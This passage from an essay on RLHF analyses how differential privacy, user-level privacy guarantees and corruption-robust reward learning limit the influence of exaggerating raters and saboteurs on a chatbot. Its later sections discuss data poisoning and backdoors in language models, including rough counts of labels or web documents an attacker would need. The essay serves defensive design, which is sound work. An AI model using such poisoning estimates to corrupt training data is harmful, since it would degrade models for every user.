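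Spenkuch's method suggests a more promising approach, because he compared two reports that gave voters different reasons to be honest. Developers could tell one randomly chosen group of raters that their votes will shape the next model and another that their votes are only for research, and keep both promises. The groups should have the same tastes on average, so if the first group voted more consistently for its favourite styles, strategy would be a likely reason, though people might also take more care when their votes count. This experiment could estimate how common exaggeration is, but it could not identify which raters were exaggerating.

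## Which threat model should set the limit on one person's influence?

Developers who can't tell an exaggerating rater from an enthusiastic one can still limit how much either changes the model. How tight the limit should be depends on what kind of dishonest rater they expect. A rater who wants slightly blunter answers has little reason to lie if lying gains her almost nothing, but a saboteur will still do whatever damage he can.

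### How a limit on influence removes the reason to lie

Computer scientists devised differential privacy so that nobody could learn much about one person from the result of a computation. In *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, McSherry and Talwar pointed out that differential privacy also limits what a person can gain by lying.

Suppose that two sets of ratings, $D$ and $D'$, differ only in what one person submitted. A training procedure $M$ that involves some chance is differentially private at level $\varepsilon$ if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

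$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

At $\varepsilon=0.01$, one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.01, so it cannot raise a 20% chance above about 20.2%. The randomness usually comes from noise that the developers add.

Let $T$ be the average value of the finished model to a rater who reports honestly, on a scale from 0 for the worst model to 1 for the best, and let $L$ be its average value when she lies. Her lie makes no model more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely, so $L\le e^{\varepsilon}T$, and therefore

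$$L-T\;\le\;(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,T\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}-1.$$

At $\varepsilon=0.01$ she can gain at most about 0.01 by lying, or one hundredth of the distance between the worst model and the best. This bound holds for every lie and for any ratings from the others, so the procedure is approximately incentive compatible. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz, 2010) gives the full argument.

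McSherry and Talwar's best-known procedure, the *exponential mechanism*, chooses among options at random but favours the popular ones. With one vote per person, it picks each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\varepsilon v/2}$, where $v$ is the number of votes for it. Suppose 510 of 1,000 raters vote for blunt answers and 490 for gentle ones. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, the mechanism picks blunt answers only 52.5% of the time. If a million raters split in the same proportions, the odds in favour of blunt answers are $e^{100}$ to 1. In both cases, one rater who switches sides changes the odds by a factor of $e^{0.01}$. When many people vote, a strict limit on each person's influence can therefore have little effect on the result.

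A large number of voters doesn't limit influence by itself. *Mechanism Design in Large Games* (Kearns, Pai and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a planner who sends a whole crowd to the beach if fewer than half of them are beach lovers, and to the mountains otherwise. When mountain lovers are barely in the majority, one of them can send everyone to the mountains by posing as a beach lover. This can happen in a crowd of any size because the planner's rule switches abruptly at one half. Random choice of the kind the exponential mechanism makes replaces that switch with a gradual change in probabilities.

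Kearns and colleagues study a service that advises each player in a large game, and they limit how much one person's information can change the advice that others receive. Joining the service and following its advice is then nearly the best that anyone can do. They assume that people who join report truthfully, so their theorem covers whether to join, not whether to lie. Their guarantee, called *joint differential privacy*, may still be useful for a chatbot that adapts to each user. The answers a user gets should depend heavily on her preferences, so it makes sense to limit only her influence on the answers other people get.

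### The incentive that remains

Under such a limit, a rater gains almost as much from an honest report as from the best lie, but the same is true of any other report. Nissim and colleagues object that honesty has no particular advantage, and that some lies may do slightly better. Exaggeration is such a lie in ordinary pooled training. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that if the model follows its reward scores with some randomness, a rater always gains more by exaggerating further.

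A strict influence limit can shrink a rater's gain from misreporting to less than 0.01. But voting for her favourite every time takes no effort, so she may do it anyway, and so may thousands of others.

Nissim and colleagues use a lottery to give people a reason to report truthfully. In their example, a government can fund two of three retraining programmes, and each person then joins whichever funded programme he prefers. Someone might rank his second choice last to improve the chances of his first. To prevent this, the government usually applies the exponential mechanism to people's reports, but with a small probability $q$ it funds a random pair and assigns each person to whichever of the two he ranked higher, so someone who misreports risks being assigned to the one he likes less.

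Honesty is strictly best if $q\,p\,\gamma\ge2\varepsilon$, where $p$ is the smallest chance of drawing a pair that would expose a given lie and $\gamma$ is the smallest loss such a pair causes the liar. If the three pairs are equally likely and each step down a person's ranking means losing a third of the scale, $p$ and $\gamma$ are both one third. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the government would then need the random draw about 2% of the time. With $n$ people, the average loss compared with the best choice is of order $\sqrt{\ln n/n}$.

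A chatbot's developers could copy this only if they personalise the chatbot, because they can't penalise one user alone through a model that behaves identically for everyone. In a small share of cases, they might apply a user's ratings literally to her own version. Someone who pretended to hate every warning would then get none, including those she wanted.

### Two hundred and fifty people, or one person with 250 labels

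The guarantee weakens quickly when people act together. If $k$ people change their data, the factor becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. In *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, Pai and Roth (2018) count this group protection as an advantage over ordinary strategyproof rules, which generally offer no guarantee against collusion. But the protection is only useful while $k$ is well below $1/\varepsilon$, which is 100 people at $\varepsilon=0.01$.

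For 250 people at that level, the factor is $e^{2.5}$, or about 12. The formula then limits their gain to 11.2, which is no limit because the gain can't exceed 1. A sharper calculation doesn't help much, since the group could still raise the chance of the outcome it wants from 7.6% to 92.4% without violating the guarantee.

If the guarantee covers only one label, the same arithmetic applies to a single rater who gives many labels. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) provides this kind of guarantee through *randomised response*, which keeps each label with probability $e^{\varepsilon}/(e^{\varepsilon}+1)$ before training and otherwise flips it. At $\varepsilon=1$ it keeps 73% of labels. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ it keeps 50.25%, so an honest 70% preference becomes 50.1% of the recorded labels. Distinguishing that from a tie would take about a million labels.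 Even with this much noise, the limit for a rater who gives 250 labels is the same factor of 12 as for the group of 250 people.

The few-sample results are therefore relevant to ordinary raters. An active user could give 250 ratings in a weekend, or in about eight months at one a day, and a model can learn a good deal from that many samples when its other data hardly conflict with them. A per-label guarantee fails in this case because it is calculated as if her ratings came from 250 unrelated people who happened to agree.

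The remedy is to limit the influence of each person instead of each label. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) defines a privacy guarantee that covers all of a user's labels together. The per-label guarantee is the special case in which each user gives one label. The paper assumes that the prompts and answers are public and protects only the labels. That assumption suits paid labellers, but the guarantee would not cover an odd phrase that a chat user repeats in every prompt.

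Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024) show in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* how uneven protection can be when the unit is a single record. In their training set of 240,173 Enron emails, the median sender wrote two emails and the most prolific wrote 5,049. With a guarantee of $\varepsilon=0.01$ per email, the factor would be 1.02 for the median sender and a 22-digit number for the most prolific. Ratings are probably spread unevenly across people too, given how few of BlenderBot 3's users rated anything.

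Chua and colleagues compare two ways of protecting the whole person. Developers can keep at most $k$ records from each person and treat those as a group. Or they can limit each person's effect at every training step:

1. Draw a random batch of users and compute the push that each user's records would give the model's parameters.
2. Average the pushes from one user's records into a single push.
3. Shrink any user's push that is longer than a fixed length $C$.
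4. Average over the users, add random noise in proportion to $C$, and update the model.

A sender with 5,000 emails can then push the model no harder at each step than a sender with two. The third step alone limits how hard anyone can push, and the noise turns that limit into a formal guarantee.

The guarantee can make a model's predictions much worse. When Chua and colleagues fine-tuned a small GPT-2 model on up to ten emails per person, its perplexity (lower is better) was 19.5 with no guarantee, 28.5 at $\varepsilon=8$ and 35.2 at $\varepsilon=1$. On a set of book summaries, with each book as the unit, perplexity rose much less, from 25.6 with no guarantee to 27.3 at $\varepsilon=1$. But even $\varepsilon=1$, which privacy researchers treat as strict, may do almost nothing to discourage lying, because it only caps the gain from lying at $e-1$, about 1.7, and nobody can gain more than 1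 anyway.

Developers may lose less model quality if they protect only part of the training. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) adds the protection only while the reward model learns from the ratings. Anything the developers then build from the reward model keeps the same guarantee, so long as they don't use the ratings again. Later training can magnify small differences in the reward model's scores, but the chance that the finished model is rude, for example, still changes by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$.

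*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) reports a small performance loss from privacy on mathematical tasks, where the reward signal still raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points over a control without it. However, the privacy guarantee covers one prompt, and the rewards come from automatic checks of the answers, not people's preferences.

### Designing for the worst attacker

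One option is to assume that anyone who supplies data may be a saboteur. The strongest reason is that raters and attackers give feedback in the same way, and a rater's answers alone don't reveal her motive. A limit that holds for every possible motive doesn't depend on developers guessing motives correctly.

Differential privacy provides such a limit. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, give an attacker a cost that measures how far the finished model is from what he wants. They prove that by changing $k$ training items, he cannot reduce his expected cost below $e^{-k\varepsilon}$ times its original value. To divide the cost by $\tau$, he needs at least

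$$k\;\ge\;\frac{\ln\tau}{\varepsilon}$$

items. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, he needs at least 70 to halve it and 231 to cut it to a tenth. The attacks that Ma and colleagues built did less damage than the theory allows, so the protection may be stronger in practice. But many practical methods use a weaker guarantee that tolerates a small extra probability of failure, and under it an attacker with enough items might reduce his cost to zero.

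The same inequality limits how much one person can harm others. If a disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance without a certain person's data, then at $\varepsilon=0.01$ including that data raises the chance to at most 1.01 in 10,000. This holds even if the person wants the disaster to happen.

The main objection is the cost of covering groups. Suppose that a million raters score each of eleven levels of bluntness from 0 to 1, and that the exponential mechanism picks a level. With 95% probability, the total score of its choice is within

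$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{11}{0.05}$$

of the best possible total. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 1,080 points, or 0.001 per rater. To give a team of 250 saboteurs as little influence as one person has at that level, the developers would have to lower $\varepsilon$ to 0.00004. The possible loss then rises to about 270,000 points, or 0.27 per rater, so everyone could get a noticeably worse model because a team of saboteurs might exist.

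A worst-case limit also restricts the influence of sincere minorities. Suppose that 50 people use a chatbot in Icelandic and all report the same grammatical mistake. Without their ratings, the model would have a 10% chance of getting the grammar right. At $\varepsilon=0.01$ per person, their ratings can raise that chance to at most 16.5%, even if they are all correct. The same limit would apply to 50 false accounts, because the guarantee doesn't depend on who is honest.

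Even then, the protection may fail against backdoors at levels that are practical for developers. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) reviews earlier tests in which noisy, clipped training gave some protection against particular poisoning attacks but unpromising results against backdoors. It also cites researchers who claim that differential privacy alone cannot defend against poisoning.

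### Designing for self-interested raters

Developers could instead assume that raters only want a chatbot they like. This is probably true of most people who press thumbs-up, and if lying gains them less than 0.01, few would study other people's ratings to find the best lie.

Designing for such raters also allows rules that add no noise, such as medians. A developer who lets raters gain a little from lying can avoid the large loss of quality that exact strategyproofness can cause. The developer doesn't have to reduce the influence of 50 Icelandic speakers to stop a hypothetical team of 50 saboteurs.

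Limiting how much a liar can gain does not limit the harm she does. In the example adapted from Kleine Buening and colleagues, if no lie gained more than Ada's lie about semicolons, the procedure would be approximately incentive compatible to within 0.01, but one person could still ruin the model for everyone else.

Differential privacy avoids this problem because it limits each person's influence on the model, which also keeps the gain from misreporting small. Rules that limit only the gain still have the problem. Their assumptions exclude anyone who enjoys the damage, because such a person values the model most when it is worst for others.

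Some people also gain from a model in ways unrelated to using it. The 0.01 is a fraction of what the person has at stake. For a rater who wants shorter answers, that fraction may be worth less than the effort of a click. For a company that would earn 5 million dollars more if a chatbot recommended its kettles, it is worth up to 50,000 dollars, enough to pay someone to lie. A threat model based on self-interest therefore fits ordinary users fairly well but gives little information about people who rate answers for a living or for a client.

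### Assuming that some of the labels are wrong

Between the two lies a group of training methods that assume a small share of the preference data is wrong, whatever the cause. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) allows an attacker to see the whole dataset and rewrite any share $c$ of it, including the answers as well as the labels. Its simplest method alternates between fitting the reward model to a $1-c$ share of the comparisons and reselecting the share that the model explains best. The later training also uses a method that is robust to corrupted data.

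They prove that the result falls short of the best model by at most an amount that grows with $c$. If the data cover every feature of the answers well, this limit is almost proportional to $c$. Under weaker conditions, it grows with $\sqrt{c}$ or the fourth root of $c$. For an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data ($c = 0.001$), those factors are 0.001, 0.03 and 0.18, before multiplying by constants that depend on the problem. So even for a method designed to resist corruption, a roughly proportional guarantee depends on good coverage.

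Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, give every comparison its own correction, $\delta_i$. The probability that the model assigns to the recorded choice becomes

$$\sigma\big(r(\text{winner})-r(\text{loser})+\delta_i\big),$$

and training pays a penalty of $\lambda|\delta_i|$ for using the correction. If a label strongly contradicts the scores, the correction absorbs most of the contradiction. Their formula for the best correction implies that no label pushes on the scores with a force greater than $\lambda$, whereas an ordinary label can push with a force of up to 1.

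With $s$ wrong labels among $n$ comparisons, the error in the learned scores is then of order $s/n$ plus a term that the method would have even with clean data. This is close to a proportional influence bound. If one user gives 250 false labels, her part of the error is a hundred times smaller with a million comparisons than with 10,000.

But the bound applies to the average over all the comparisons in the data. In the earlier example, 250 false votes reversed the majority on medieval falconry in a dataset of about a million comparisons. If that moved the model's lead by 2 points on the 750 comparisons about falconry, the average squared error would rise by only about 0.003. A guarantee of this kind can therefore hold even when one person controls the model's preferences on a rare topic.

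Both methods also assume that there is one true reward, so they can mistake sincere disagreement for error. Suppose that 70% of raters honestly prefer answer A and 30% honestly prefer B. Ordinary training gives A a 70% chance of winning. With Bukharin and colleagues' correction and $\lambda=0.4$, the force from each B vote stops at 0.4, and the two sides balance when

$$0.7\,(1-p)=0.3\times0.4,$$

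which gives A a chance $p$ of about 83%. The method of Mandal and colleagues has a similar effect in this case. If it discards the worst-fitting tenth of the votes, it discards only votes for B, and A's share rises to 78%.

These methods limit the damage a strategic rater can do as long as false labels stay within the assumed share. If one rater in 1,000 reports a mild 73% preference as 100%, only 0.027% of all labels are false. If every rater does so, 27% are false, far more than the small share the theory requires. The methods also don't make honest reporting a rater's best strategy. A rater who exaggerates in the majority's direction keeps all her labels, while her opponents lose some of theirs. We can't tell from the experiments how much this matters, because Bukharin and colleagues tested their method on simulated mistakes and random flips.

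### Different limits for different channels

A developer can use different threat models for different sources of data. It makes sense to set the strictest limits on the people with the most control over the data, such as web authors, and to protect rarely touched behaviours more strictly than contested ones.

This approach has two weaknesses. First, limits on separate channels add up. As Pai and Roth explain, two procedures that each guarantee $\varepsilon$ guarantee only $2\varepsilon$ together, so someone who is both a paid rater and a chat user has both allowances. Second, if web text has no limit, a strict limit on ratings doesn't protect the finished model against a saboteur, who can publish web pages instead.

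The developers also have to know which behaviours are contested, and nobody would think to list semicolon use in advance. Counting the ratings on each topic helps, but the network may not separate behaviours along the same lines as those topics. Besides capping each person's influence, the developers could require a minimum number of different people to rate a topic before their ratings change the model's behaviour on it. The 50 Icelandic speakers might then wait longer for their correction, though an expert could check the grammar in the meantime.

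Varying the limits still looks better than either uniform rule. Designing only for self-interested raters would leave web text open to attackers who need only a few hundred documents. Designing for the worst attacker everywhere would add heavy noise to millions of ratings on questions such as length and bluntness, where one person's votes have little effect. The limit for ordinary ratings should therefore be set for a self-interested rater, apply to everything one person submits, and be tighter where few other people have rated.

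A citizens' panel, a group chosen to represent the public, needs different treatment because it is so small. With 100 members and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the possible loss from the exponential mechanism would be 1,080 points, while the maximum total is only 100, so the noise could outweigh the panel's opinion. A simple vote or a median fits better. Each member then has one hundredth of the votes, which is a large but known share, and if all members answer every question, no topic the panel considers depends on a handful of people.

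The table applies this reasoning to four channels. "Proportional" means in proportion to a person's share of the data on the behaviour in question.

| Channel | Threat model that fits | Unit of the bound | Proportional bound for contested behaviours | Proportional bound for rarely touched behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Self-interested raters, with an occasional saboteur | All of one person's labels | Defensible, because developers know who gave each label | Defensible only if several raters judge each topic and each has a cap per topic |
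| Public thumbs feedback | Self-interested users on common topics; an attacker with many accounts on rare ones | All of one person's prompts and ratings, counting linked accounts together | Defensible with a cap on ratings per person | Not defensible; set a minimum number of different people |
| Citizens' panel | Self-interested members, some of whom lobbyists may approach | All of one member's votes | Defensible, with one vote each | Defensible if every member answers every question |
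| Open web text | An attacker who writes whole documents | One author or source, where developers can identify it | A rough estimate at best | Not defensible; a few hundred documents may be enough |
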